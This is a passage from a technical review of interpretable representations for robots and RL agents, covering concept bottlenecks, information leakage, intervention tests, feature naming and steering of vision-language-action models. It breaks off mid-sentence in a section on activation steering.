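Fixing the number of slots also builds in an assumption about how many objects a scene contains. Chapin and colleagues found that ten slots were too few for simulated scenes with many unfamiliar objects, some of which ended up in the same slot as the gripper or the target. With 20 slots, the success rate rose from 46% to 60% in cluttered scenes but fell from 76% to about 61% in ordinary ones, probably because the extra slots split single objects into parts.

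A false prior can also produce a representation that is useful but misleading to people who interpret it. For example, a corridor might have 11 squares, numbered 0 to 10, and a teleporter that sends the robot from square 10 back to square 0. If the representation is the square's number, one lap contains ten changes of 1 and one of 10, so the squared changes add up to 110. If the encoder instead arranges the squares in a circle with neighbours one unit apart, the total is 11, so temporal coherence favours the circle. The circle suits a planner, because squares 0 and 10 are one move apart, but a person who reads distance in the representation as distance in the corridor would wrongly conclude that the two ends are neighbours.

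### Geometry without names

Even when the priors are true, they don't determine the representation's axes. All four of Jonschkowski's losses depend only on the lengths of differences between states, so rotating or flipping the whole representation does not change the losses. He notes that the axes for the robot's position can come out rotated or flipped from one experiment to the next. The same freedom makes features unidentifiable from unlabelled data. The priors do determine much of the rest, such as which situations lie close together and how far each action moves the state.

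Naming the axes afterwards can take very few labels. If the learned states are an exact linear function of the robot's position in the room, plus an offset, the map has six unknown coefficients, and three known positions that are not on one line are enough to determine them. Real representations are noisier and need more labels, but this still compares well with the 300 labelled states that a concept bottleneck needed for a small grid world.

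One of Jonschkowski's later priors can give a coordinate a known meaning without any labels. For the ball-and-cup game, he added a loss that is lower when each motor command matches the acceleration along one particular coordinate. Since the designer knows what each motor does, they can interpret that coordinate as describing what the motor pushes. Jonschkowski considers the results preliminary, and the coordinates were still harder to interpret than in the simpler tasks.

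This approach can capture only the things that a robot moves directly. The distance from a mug to a laptop matters because of what a person values, not because of any law of physics. With robotic priors, that preference can enter only through the reward. If the reward doesn't depend on the laptop, the causality loss doesn't train the encoder to represent it, whereas a person could supply a label for it before any spill occurs.

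## Testing whether a feature means what its label says

A household robot might have a unit labelled "the door is open" that matches the door's actual state in 95% of images. That accuracy doesn't show whether the unit also carries other information or whether the robot's actions depend on the unit, and each question needs a separate test.

| Question | Test | Result that supports the label |
|---|---|---|
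| Can the concept be read from the representation? | Compare the unit with true labels on new observations, or fit a linear probe as the SIRL experiments did | Accuracy well above that of a probe fitted to shuffled labels |
| Does the unit carry only that concept? | Try to predict other quantities from the unit | It predicts them no better than the true label does |
| Does the agent act on the concept? | Set the unit to a chosen value and watch the agent | Behaviour changes in the way the label implies |

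Passing one test doesn't imply passing the others. Suppose the robot should go through the door if it is open and wait if it is closed. A unit could track the door perfectly and encode nothing else, while the policy uses a clock to decide when the robot goes. Overwriting the unit wouldn't change the robot's actions. Another unit might respond to the light in the hall, which is usually on when the door is open. Overwriting it would make the robot go or wait, as the label implies, but the unit would indicate a closed door if the door were open and the hall dark. A unit could also be accurate and control the robot's actions, yet encode other information that its label doesn't mention.

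### How a concept score can carry a second message

This last problem, leakage, arises easily when a concept is soft, meaning its unit outputs a probability instead of a yes or no. Suppose the camera image is blurry, and in images like it the door is open 65% of the time. A calibrated predictor would output 0.65. But the robot earns more reward if it also waits when someone is standing in the hall, and nobody has labelled whether someone is there. Joint training can then lead the unit to output 0.68 when the hall is empty and 0.62 when it is occupied. Both scores still count as "door open", so the concept's accuracy stays the same. The usual concept loss, cross-entropy, rises only from 0.647 to 0.649.

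The next layer can turn this small difference into a large one. Let the robot go with probability

$$P(\text{go}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-100(\hat c-0.65)}}$$

where $\hat c$ is the score. It goes 95% of the time at 0.68 and 5% of the time at 0.62. Now suppose a person sees that the door is open and corrects the score from 0.62 to 1. The correction is accurate, but it erases the only sign that the hall is occupied, and the robot carries its coffee into whoever is standing there.

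Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives formal definitions in terms of mutual information, $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $C_i$ be the true value of a concept, $\hat C_i$ the unit's output and $Y$ the answer that the task requires. The unit leaks if

$$I(\hat C_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y) \qquad\text{or}\qquad I(\hat C_i;C_j) > I(C_i;C_j)$$

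The first inequality describes task leakage, and the second describes leakage about another concept $C_j$. If the hall is occupied half the time, whether or not the door is open, the true door label contains 0 bits of information about whether the hall is occupied, while the leaky score contains 1 bit.

### The studies that found leakage

Researchers first noticed the problem in image classifiers. For *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues trained models to grade osteoarthritis in X-rays through a bottleneck with just one concept. Such a model should do no better than one given the concept's true value. But with joint training its error was lower, at 0.44 to 0.50 depending on the concept, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for a model given the true value.

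They suggested training the two parts independently, so that the second part learns from true concept values. Freezing the concept predictor before training the second part, as LICORICE does, was less effective. In their experiment, models trained with a frozen predictor also beat the true value on nine of the ten concepts, though by much less than jointly trained models did.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that freezing a concept predictor does not stop its soft scores from carrying extra information. They trained a predictor for two concepts, "this digit is a 4" and "this digit is a 5", on pictures that included no 4s or 5s. A second network then used the two frozen scores to decide whether each digit was odd or even. The true label for both concepts was "no" for every picture, so the labels could not help with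 this task and the network should have been right 50% of the time. It was right 69% of the time, because the score for "4" depends on how closely a picture resembles a 4, which helps to identify the actual digit.

Missing concepts made the leakage worse. In another experiment, the answer depended on three independent concepts, but the bottleneck had units for only two. Predicting the answer from the true values of those two gave an AUC of 0.875 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), while the jointly trained model reached 0.999. Adding an unlabelled unit did not reliably move the missing concept into it.

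Hard concepts, which pass only a yes or no to the next layer, remove the small differences between scores. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared them with soft ones, which pass on the scores themselves, using bird photographs with 112 concepts. It counted a concept prediction as correct only if all 112 concepts were correct.

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
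|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint training, concept loss weighted 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint training, concept loss weighted 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, with each concept predicted from the image and the earlier concepts | 81.4% | 81.7% |

With a low weight on the concept loss, the soft model identified species well but almost never got every concept right. When the researchers replaced predicted concepts with true ones, the jointly trained soft models got worse and the hard models improved. A hard model that predicted the concepts in sequence nearly closed the remaining gap in species accuracy, but took about twice as long to train as the plain hard model.

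Hard concepts, which take only yes-or-no values, only partly solve the problem. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a lot about simple images. A robot that needs the distance to a laptop would also lose useful detail if it received only "near" or "far".

### Newer measures and a remedy

Leakage doesn't lower a model's accuracy, so it can go unnoticed. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a classifier whose "young" concept encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps it predict that the person in the picture is male. To test for leakage, the paper ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, then trains one simple classifier on the true values of the least relevant concepts and another on their predicted values. If the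 second classifier is much more accurate, the concepts are leaking.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a harsher test, which gives each training image the concept labels of another image and retrains the model. Because the labels are now unrelated to the images, a model that relies on them should do no better than chance. On a set of photographs in 100 categories, where chance is 1%, a hard bottleneck and the paper's own model stayed at or near chance. A model that treats concepts as correlated random variables scored 5%. A label-free model was almost as accurate as with the true labels, because its final layer uses continuous concept activations. Its accuracy is therefore not evidence that its concepts match their names.

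A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both kinds of leakage for four designs, using one training run of each. Task leakage was 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck and 0.108 for one with probabilistic concepts, but only 0.002 for an energy-based design. The energy-based model predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so its low score is not evidence in its favour.

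Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. It requires each unit to predict its concept but does not penalise the unit for containing anything else, so a unit that stored the entire image would satisfy it. They add a loss that makes each unit predictable from its label alone. For their choice of distributions, it amounts to

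$$L = \gamma\,\big(f_j(x)-g(c_j)\big)^2$$

Here $f_j(x)$ is the unit's output for image $x$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The target $g(c_j)$ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The unit's value also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

The noise matters because the penalty alone does not make the output identical for every open door. When the image is unclear and the door is open with probability $p$, the output that minimises this loss is $3(2p-1)$. Probabilities of 0.62 and 0.68 therefore become 0.72 and 1.08. With the noise added, a policy could correctly identify which of these two values it received only 57% of the time, barely better than guessing. The same noise hides small but genuine differences in confidence that could help a robot act cautiously.

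### The case for allowing some leakage

Preventing leakage can greatly reduce accuracy when important concepts are missing. Espinosa Zarlenga trained bird classifiers with labels for only 22 concepts. A model restricted to those concepts identified 47.6% of the birds correctly, while one with 500 extra unlabelled units identified 73.3%. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, with AUCs of 0.939 and 0.937.

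Extra units often make corrections ineffective, because the network can get its answer from them and ignore the labelled concepts. The proposed remedy is another training loss, which sets every labelled concept to its true value and penalises a wrong final answer:

$$L_{\text{int}} = L_y\big(f(g(x \mid C:=c)),\,y\big)$$

This encourages the network to use the labelled units for what a person can supply and the other units for the rest. Corrections then worked well despite the 500 extra units. For each species, the paper also checked how many of the five inputs with the largest weights were the same as in the restricted model. The average was 4.3, compared with 2.0 without the extra loss and 4.5 between two training runs of the restricted model.

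These results show that a person can correct a leaky model, and that such a model can use its labelled concepts much as a non-leaky one does. They don't show what the other 500 units encode. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that leakage may make shortcuts easier to learn, but treats shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks and doesn't address them. Shortcuts can be the main danger in an agent. For example, a Pong agent with unlabelled units could respond correctly to every correction of the ball's position and still fail once the opponent's paddle disappears.

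All these leakage results come from classifiers. For agents, LICORICE's interventions give some indirect evidence that its policies did not rely heavily on leaked information. Reward recovered as true concept values replaced corrupted ones. If the policies had relied heavily on leaked information, the recovery would probably have been weaker, because the true values would have removed that information.

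### Which concepts a Go agent depends on

Interventions can also show how much each concept matters to an agent. In *Prism*, the policy for a seven-by-seven Go board receives only the number identifying the current concept. The researcher removed a concept by replacing the agent's move with a random legal one whenever that concept was active. The intact agent won every game against GnuGo, an open-source Go program.

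The most used concept, number 47, was active in 33.0% of positions, and removing it lowered the win rate by 9.4 percentage points. Concept 16 was active in only 15.4% of positions, but removing it lowered the win rate by 48.2 points. A designer who inspected the most common concepts first would have started with one that affected the win rate much less. However, the test measures how much random moves lower the win rate in each group of positions, not what those positions have in common.

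The K-means algorithm produced these concepts by sorting the encoder's feature vectors into 64 clusters of similar vectors, one for each concept. No person labeled them, and the paper leaves describing them in words to future work. The clusters also depend on the algorithm's random starting point. Across different starts, the agreement between clusterings was 0.21 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, and 0.59 on a more lenient measure. Repeating the clustering may therefore produce no exact counterpart to concept 16, which makes it harder to give that concept a lasting name.

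Win rates against this opponent are also a weak test of the clusters. One agent's encoder put every position it met in play into the same cluster, and the agent still won 98% of its games by responding the same way every time. The method failed on Breakout, a game of hitting a ball with a paddle, where the score per life fell from 15.1 to 0.3. Similar-looking frames can require opposite moves depending on where the ball is heading, and the clusters did not capture the ball's motion.

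*Prism* gives good evidence that the agent acts on its concepts, but those concepts have no labels to check. The tag-playing robots passed a more informative test, in which setting their strategy concept to "left" made them move left.

### Robots that encode an instruction and ignore it

Information can also be easy to read but have little influence. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested four large robot policies in scenes with several objects within reach. The original instruction for each scene named its usual target. The researchers kept the scene the same but changed the instruction to name another visible object. The table gives the share of trials in which the robot clearly approached or tried to handle each object.

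| Policy | Setting | Newly named object | Original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

With the original instructions, all four succeeded in at least 98% of the simulated trials. An ordinary test of task success would have suggested that they followed instructions well.

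The researchers then fitted linear probes to the internal representations of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The probes identified the newly named object almost perfectly, so the policies had not lost the instruction. This test is fairly easy to pass, because the probes used the part of the representation that comes from the instruction's words. A network can preserve the word "BBQ" without connecting it to the right bottle. In one example, π0.5's attention from the words "BBQ sauce" stayed on the tomato sauce, which the robot then picked up.

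Language did have some influence. Replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success from 98.2% to 64.9% on these tasks, and from 98.0% to 11.7% on a set where the same scene is paired with many goals. The policies may have learned to use the instruction mainly when the scene alone does not identify the task, which would fit the earlier finding that π0 could take its task from the camera viewpoint. After fine-tuning, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 also organised their representations of instructions more by scene and less by target. Jiang and colleagues note that these internal measurements do not establish the cause of the failure.

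Activation patching comes closer to a causal account. In Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*,

 the researchers ran π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 with a corrupted instruction, copied one layer's activations from a run with the original instruction, and measured how much this changed the error in the predicted action. A large change means that the layer carries information on which the action depends. Both models reacted relatively little to more abstract wording or to objects that were not in the scene, but strongly to an empty instruction and to reversed directions such as "left" for "right".

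In GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction in the instruction had some of the largest effects on the action but left the overall geometry of the activations almost unchanged. Someone who compared only the activations could have concluded that the change did not matter. The study used recorded demonstrations of the original tasks, so it shows where language influences the action but not whether the robot would carry out the altered instruction correctly.

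A similar intervention can test which parts of an image a policy uses. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) blur random parts of the image and measure how much the predicted action changes. Their score is the share of the most influential regions that lies in the irrelevant background. If 5 of the 20 most influential regions are background, the score is 0.25, and a policy that ignores the background scores 0. They report that this score predicts how well a policy performs in unfamiliar conditions. The method requires someone to mark the background first, and like gaze, it identifies only a place in the image.

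### Tests on people

Researchers usually judge concept-based models by how accurate their concepts and answers are and how they respond to corrections, as Espinosa Zarlenga notes. A computer can calculate all three without involving a person, so they don't measure whether the concepts help someone who works with the agent.

The user studies of State2Explanation, FLEX and ASQ address parts of this question, but none measured whether people could predict the agent's next action or whether they relied on the agent more when it was right than when it was wrong.

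To test directly whether concepts help people predict an agent's behaviour, researchers could show one group the agent's concepts and another group only its behaviour. Both groups would then predict what the agent will do in new situations, including some in which a concept is wrong. To test correction, researchers could let participants change the concepts themselves, without telling them which ones are wrong. The tag and LICORICE experiments used perfect corrections, so they didn't test whether people can find the wrong concepts.

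Trust needs a separate measure, because more trust is not always better. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, of which 80 are right. If seeing its concepts leads people to accept 78 of the right actions and 18 of the wrong ones, they decide correctly 80 times, the same as if they had accepted everything. If they instead accept 76 right actions and 6 wrong ones, they decide correctly 90 times, although they accept fewer actions overall.

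Leakage would show up in the prediction test. If the robot's display shows "door open" for scores of both 0.62 and 0.68, but the robot waits at one score and goes at the other, users cannot tell from the display which it will do.

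## What human knowledge costs and gains compared with learning freely

A designer who chooses an agent's features must pay for labels and test whether the features match them, and the agent may be unable to act on anything those features leave out. An agent that learns freely, from reward, imitation or unlabelled data alone, avoids these problems, but people may be unable to understand or correct its features. The comparison depends on performance, how much work people do, how well the features suit new tasks, and whether the agent can discover something people don't already know.

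### What a missing concept costs

Suppose a robot must set a full mug on whichever half of a table is free. Its bottleneck has two concepts, "there is a laptop on the table" and "the mug is full". The laptop is on the left in state A and on the right in state B. Both concepts are true in both states, so the part of the network that chooses the action receives the same input.

If the robot chooses the right half with probability $p$, it succeeds with probability $p$ in state A and $1-p$ in state B. When the two states are equally common, its average success rate is one half, whatever the value of $p$. If state A makes up 70% of cases, the best it can do is always choose the right half and succeed 70% of the time. For a single decision, the general limit is

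$$\text{best success rate} = \sum_{c} P(c)\,\max_a P(a \text{ is right} \mid c)$$

where $c$ runs over the possible combinations of concept values. More training cannot raise this limit, and neither can a person who corrects the concepts, because they are already correct. A third concept, "the laptop is on the left", raises it to 100%.

A list of concepts is complete for a task if it captures everything in the observation that bears on the right answer. Espinosa Zarlenga writes this condition as

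$$I(Y;X\mid C)\approx 0$$

The left-hand side is the information that the observation $X$ gives about the answer $Y$ once the concepts $C$ are known. In the mug example, it is 1 bit when the two states are equally common and 0.88 bits when state A makes up 70% of cases. Adding the third concept reduces it to 0.

The damage can grow or shrink over many steps. A robot that must make three such placements in a row, with the laptop moved at random each time, succeeds only one time in eight. But an agent with a memory may be able to tell two states apart if its concepts had different values earlier.

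Missing and inaccurate concepts harm learning in different ways. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* varied the number and accuracy of concepts in a grid world. Improving accuracy let the policy reach the same reward in fewer training steps, whereas adding concepts raised the reward it could eventually reach.

A bottleneck can leave an agent's performance nearly unchanged if it keeps the distinctions that matter. In *Prism*, adding one to agents that play Go did not measurably reduce their performance. One agent appeared to improve, probably because the version without a bottleneck still made random exploratory moves during testing. But the bottleneck's concepts were unnamed clusters, so the result does not show that a list of concepts written by people would have worked as well.

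Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept lists are usually incomplete, because labels are expensive and designers cannot foresee every concept a future task will need. Having a language model write the list has not solved the problem, since classifiers built this way still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that with an incomplete list, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. In a strict bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts, though, the concept values completely determine what the action-choosing part receives, so a person can trace why the mug robot treats the two states alike, but cannot use those concepts to explain which half of the table is free.

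### Concept embeddings as a way out

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, tried to remove the limit without adding a separate unlabelled channel. They replace each concept's single number with a vector, called a concept embedding. For every image, the network computes two vectors for concept $i$, one for "true" ($\hat c_i^+$) and one for "false" ($\hat c_i^-$), and a probability $\hat p_i$ that the concept is true. It then passes on a mixture:

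$$\hat c_i = \hat p_i\,\hat c_i^+ + (1-\hat p_i)\,\hat c_i^-$$

Suppose the "true" vector is $(2,1)$, the "false" vector is $(-1,0)$, and the network wrongly gives the concept a probability of 0.1. The mixture is then $(-0.7, 0.1)$. If a person who knows the concept is true sets the probability to 1, the mixture becomes $(2,1)$. To make the network respond to such corrections, training randomly replaces each predicted probability with the true value, a quarter of the time in the main experiments.

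Because both vectors depend on the image, they can encode more information than the label. In the mug example, the "true" vector for "there is a laptop on the table" might be $(2,1)$ when the laptop is on the left and $(2,-1)$ when it is on the right. The probability is 1 in both cases, but the policy can now tell left from right and succeed every time.

In a synthetic classification task with incomplete concepts, embeddings beat ordinary bottlenecks by up to 45%. On photographs of faces, with labels for only six concepts and 256 possible answers, they did about 5% better than a network trained without concepts. Concept labels can therefore improve performance if the network can also use information that the labels leave out.

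With this method, each concept loses its simple meaning. The mug robot would display the same concept values while choosing opposite halves of the table, and a person watching could not tell why. A person can set a concept's probability but cannot sensibly edit the numbers in its vectors.

When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues deliberately set a few concepts to the wrong value, embeddings lost less accuracy than ordinary bottlenecks did. They suggest that the vectors for the wrong value still carried useful information about the task. This protects against a user's mistakes, but it also means that setting a concept to "false" does not remove all the information the network got from it.

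*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) found that concept embeddings generally carry a lot of leaked information about the task, and that corrections can work very well even in models with severe leakage. A successful correction therefore does not rule out leakage.

The alternative of a separate unlabelled residual has a different weakness, because correcting a concept usually leaves the residual unchanged. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, address this by learning how the concepts and the residual vary together, using a multivariate normal distribution. When a person corrects a concept, the model also updates the residual to the value it would expect given the correction. For one concept $c$ and one residual number $r$, the expected value becomes

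$$\mathbb E[r\mid c] = \mu_r + \frac{\sigma_{rc}}{\sigma_c^2}\,(c-\mu_c)$$

where $\mu_r$ and $\mu_c$ are the values expected before the correction, $\sigma_{rc}$ is the covariance and $\sigma_c^2$ is the concept's variance. If the covariance is 0.6 and the variance is 1, a correction that raises the concept by 2 raises the residual by 1.2. On several benchmarks with incomplete concepts, the method predicted better than competing methods and still responded well to corrections. But the residual remains unnamed, so a person who corrects a concept also changes something they cannot read.

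### Does better structure always take more work?

Bobu and colleagues conclude in their survey of robot representations that better structure improves alignment and task performance, but "always with the unavoidable tradeoff of more human effort". People can spend this effort collecting more examples of the task, building explicit features, or designing training exercises that lead a network to form useful features by itself.

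The claim is true in the narrow sense that giving a label takes more time than not giving one. It is less convincing if the aim is to reach a given level of performance, because learning without labelled features can also take a lot of human work. According to the same survey, robots trained directly from observations to actions may need thousands of demonstrations per task. Bobu and colleagues also argue there that teaching the representation first should need less supervision overall, since a representation is smaller than the task and several tasks can share it.

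The two statements are compatible if structure costs more at the start and saves work later. Let $F$ be the time it takes to teach the features, $t$ the time per task afterwards, and $d$ the time per task without them. Over $n$ tasks, teaching the features saves time when

$$F + nt < nd, \qquad\text{that is, when}\quad n > \frac{F}{d-t}$$

If the features take an hour to teach and reduce the time per task from 20 minutes to 5, teaching them saves time overall from the fifth task onwards. This is probably worthwhile for a household robot, but may not be for a robot that will only do one task.

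Some structure also takes less human effort to provide than the claim suggests. Feature traces produced better rewards than the same number of full demonstrations, and LICORICE needed thousands of times fewer labels than joint training. Task descriptions often exist already, and building a physical regularity into the loss requires no labelled examples.

Extra human effort does not guarantee better structure. In one comparison the survey describes, features taught one at a time had a third of the alignment error of raw observations, but noisy taught features had about the same error as raw observations. In the similarity-query experiments, a random embedding often beat encoders pretrained on preferences, so the preference answers used for pretraining had often made the results worse.

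Methods also differ in whose time they use. Physical priors require an expert once, while similarity queries can take an hour of each user's time. Language models can now write features and label images, which shifts people's work from producing labels to checking them. Most of the experiments count labels, traces or demonstrations, but a fair test of the claim would record the total hours designers and users spend on each approach until the agents perform equally well.

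### Do human-like features carry over to new tasks?

As Muttenthaler and colleagues recount, Sucholutsky and Griffiths found in 2023 a U-shaped relation between how closely a model's representations align with people's and how well it learns from few examples. Models whose representations were either very similar to people's or very different from them needed much less data than models with medium similarity.

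A simple calculation suggests how representations very different from people's could still be useful. Suppose a model and a person are each asked which of two pictures is more like a third, and they give the same answer with probability $q$. If both answers are equally common, the model's answer provides $1-\mathcal H(q)$ bits of information about the person's, where $\mathcal H$ is the binary entropy. This is 1 bit when they always agree, 0.53 bits when they agree 90% of the time and 0 bits at 50%. It is also 0.53 bits at 10% and 1 bit when they never agree, because someone could reverse the model's answers.

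Similarity to people is therefore one way to learn efficiently, but not the only one. A partly aligned model could be worse than one that had learned freely. However, the U shape comes from comparing different models, so it doesn't establish that a single model would get worse and then better as training moved its features towards people's. A model whose features differ most from people's may learn quickly but be no easier for a person to understand.

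Performance on a familiar task is also a poor guide to how human-like a model is. The review by Muttenthaler and colleagues cites work from 2021 in which models that recognised objects better often agreed less with human judgements. It also notes that a learned linear transformation could close much of the gap for many vision models. These models had apparently learned much of the information that people use but weighted it differently.

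Later studies changed the models directly. In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned vision models on people's judgements of image similarity. The models improved at several tasks, including counting objects, estimating depth and dividing images into regions, and largely kept their performance on others, such as medical images. The AligNet models, trained on human-like similarity judgements, also generalised better to other vision tasks.

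Labels for some concepts can similarly help a model organise information about others. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained two bird classifiers with a quarter of the usual concepts, then fitted a simple model to predict the other three-quarters from each bottleneck. Average accuracy was 94.3% for the bottleneck with concept embeddings and 91.8% for the one with the labelled concepts plus separate unlabelled units.

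Whether human-like features help an agent probably depends on who sets its future tasks. In the tile game, agents trained to predict people's descriptions did better than the plain agent on boards people found natural, but worse on the control boards. A household robot gets its tasks from people, so human-like features should usually suit it. They are less obviously useful for problems where the right distinctions have nothing to do with how people see the world.

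### What a human vocabulary might exclude

The strongest general argument for learning freely is Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of AI research, including work on chess, Go, speech and vision. He found that researchers kept building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped at first. But general methods that could use more computing power, mainly search and learning, eventually overtook those programs. The finding that a wider plain network matched specialised multi-task designs fits this pattern.

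Early chess programs relied on human knowledge. AlphaZero, one of the best-known examples of learning freely, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in *PNAS* in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues asked whether people could learn anything new from AlphaZero.

They treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal representation and searched for the simplest vector that met certain conditions:

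$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that the concept's conditions hold}$$

The sum of absolute values, $\lVert v\rVert_1$, favours vectors with few non-zero entries. The conditions tie the vector to particular positions or sequences of moves. The researchers then kept only concepts that were teachable and new. A concept was teachable if another AI agent that lacked it could learn it and use it to choose better moves. It was new if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but absent from the representation of human games.

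Four top grandmasters solved puzzles based on these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves. Afterwards, all four were better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose. In one example, AlphaZero moved its queen back to prepare to regroup on the queenside, which was the only plan that kept its advantage. Most players would continue attacking on the kingside by capturing a pawn with a rook.

This is good evidence that a freely trained agent can hold useful knowledge that experts lack but can learn. However, the study included only four exceptional players and measured improvement by their agreement with AlphaZero. The filters also favoured concepts that were easy to pass on, so it provides little evidence about knowledge people might be unable to grasp.

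Whether a concept bottleneck made of human chess terms would have prevented these discoveries depends on whether those terms determine the new concept. Suppose a plan works only when exactly one of two familiar conditions holds. A policy that receives both conditions could learn that combination even if nobody has a name for it. But if the plan depends on something that none of the listed concepts captures, the policy cannot find it, just as the mug robot cannot find the free half of the table.

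Schut and colleagues report that AlphaZero's concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that depart from traditional principles. They suggest that people have stronger prior beliefs than AlphaZero about which ideas matter in a given position. If so, labelled concepts could hinder discovery less than human rules about how to use them. They also cite earlier work that found many human-like concepts inside AlphaZero, so learning freely does not necessarily produce features foreign to people.

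Chess is also unusually well suited to learning freely. The rules are exact, an agent can play millions of games, and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A household robot can't practise millions of spills. Practice alone also can't reveal preferences, such as whether its owner wants the mug beside the laptop, so the robot can learn these only from people. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could also teach people, by showing them aspects of a task they hadn't known about.

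### Naming features after training

A designer can let an agent learn freely and then look for features that people can name, instead of choosing the concepts in advance. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) did this with large robot models, which start as vision-language models and then learn from demonstrations to produce robot actions.

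In each layer of these models, one component adds up many fixed vectors $w_i$, each multiplied by an activation $f_i(x)$ that depends on the input:

$$\text{output} = \sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i$$

These vectors lie in the same space as the model's final output, from which it chooses words or actions. The researchers could therefore name each vector by computing which words it makes more likely. For example, they could name a vector "fast" if its top words included "fast" and "quick". To test the name, they set the vector's activation to a chosen value while the robot acted.

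In a random sample of vectors from π0 and from the vision-language model it was built on, recognisable patterns were about equally common, although π0 had been trained to output only actions. The standard was fairly low, since a vector counted as having a pattern if at least 4 of its top 30 words or word pieces shared one.

The names predicted behaviour. The researchers hand-picked groups of "fast" and "slow" vectors in another model, OpenVLA. Across ten simulated tasks, activating the fast group moved the robot's hand 28% further on average than activating the slow group. Activating vectors related to "up" increased movement along the measured axis much more in late layers than in early ones. The researchers also steered a physical robot running a version of π0, after training it on demonstrations that varied in speed or height but had no labels for either.

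This approach also relies on human knowledge, even though the robot's training used no concept labels. π0 and OpenVLA could associate "fast" with faster movement because they had learned from a vast amount of human text and images. People then chose which vectors to group together and what to call them.

A name based on a list of words may not match what the feature does on new tasks. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test for features they extracted with sparse autoencoders from the internal activations of three robot policies. An earlier 2026 study by Swann and colleagues concluded that most such features were memorised, meaning they responded to a few particular episodes or scenes. It classed at most one in ten as general, and fewer than one in 200 in OpenVLA.

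Ahmed and colleagues argue that this result depends on the method. The earlier study averaged all the activations for a camera frame, and a person named each feature by looking at the episodes that activated it. They instead analysed each part of the input separately and fixed a list of possible concepts in advance. For each feature, they calculated two measures:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{times the feature fires and the concept is true}}{\text{times the feature fires}}$$

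$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{times the feature fires and the concept is true}}{\text{times the concept is true}}$$

If a feature fires 100 times and the gripper is about to close in 93 of those cases, the precision is 93%. If the gripper is about to close 400 times in total, the recall is 23%. A name counted only if it also passed the test, with a precision of at least 90%, on episodes not used to choose it. In OpenVLA, some names passed even on a task that was not used in any part of the method. The same procedure found no names in an untrained copy of the model.

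The researchers then tested whether the policies acted on these features. In OpenVLA, forcing a feature to a high value had the effect its name implied for 12 of 14 types of motion. The share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. In π0.5, however, the effect was reversed. Forcing the feature for movement in one direction reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, even though the feature's name accurately described when it was active. Someone who relied on the name to correct the robot would have moved the arm the wrong way.

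Named features can also help explain a failure. If a gripper closes before it reaches a bowl, an observer cannot tell whether the robot misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. If the feature for "about to close" is active but the one for "near the bowl" is not, the robot more likely decided to close too early. Monitoring the named features detected failures about as well as monitoring all the activations. But the written diagnosis identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases, about as often as a mechanical rule using the same record. The researchers attribute this to gaps in their list of concepts, so an incomplete list limits this approach too.

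### Steering without names

If the aim is only to make a robot succeed more often, names may be unnecessary. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, used 15 attempts at each task, labelled only as successes or failures. Their method measures how much the policy's activations vary along each direction in successful attempts. A direction with variance $\lambda$ gets the weight

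$$\mu = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\alpha^{-2}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a variance of 9 gives a weight of 0.9 and a variance of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.09. The method does the same for failures, then combines the two sets of weights to favour directions that are important in successes but not in failures. In the simplest case, where both sets use the same directions, a direction with weight $a$ in successes and $b$ in failures gets a combined weight of

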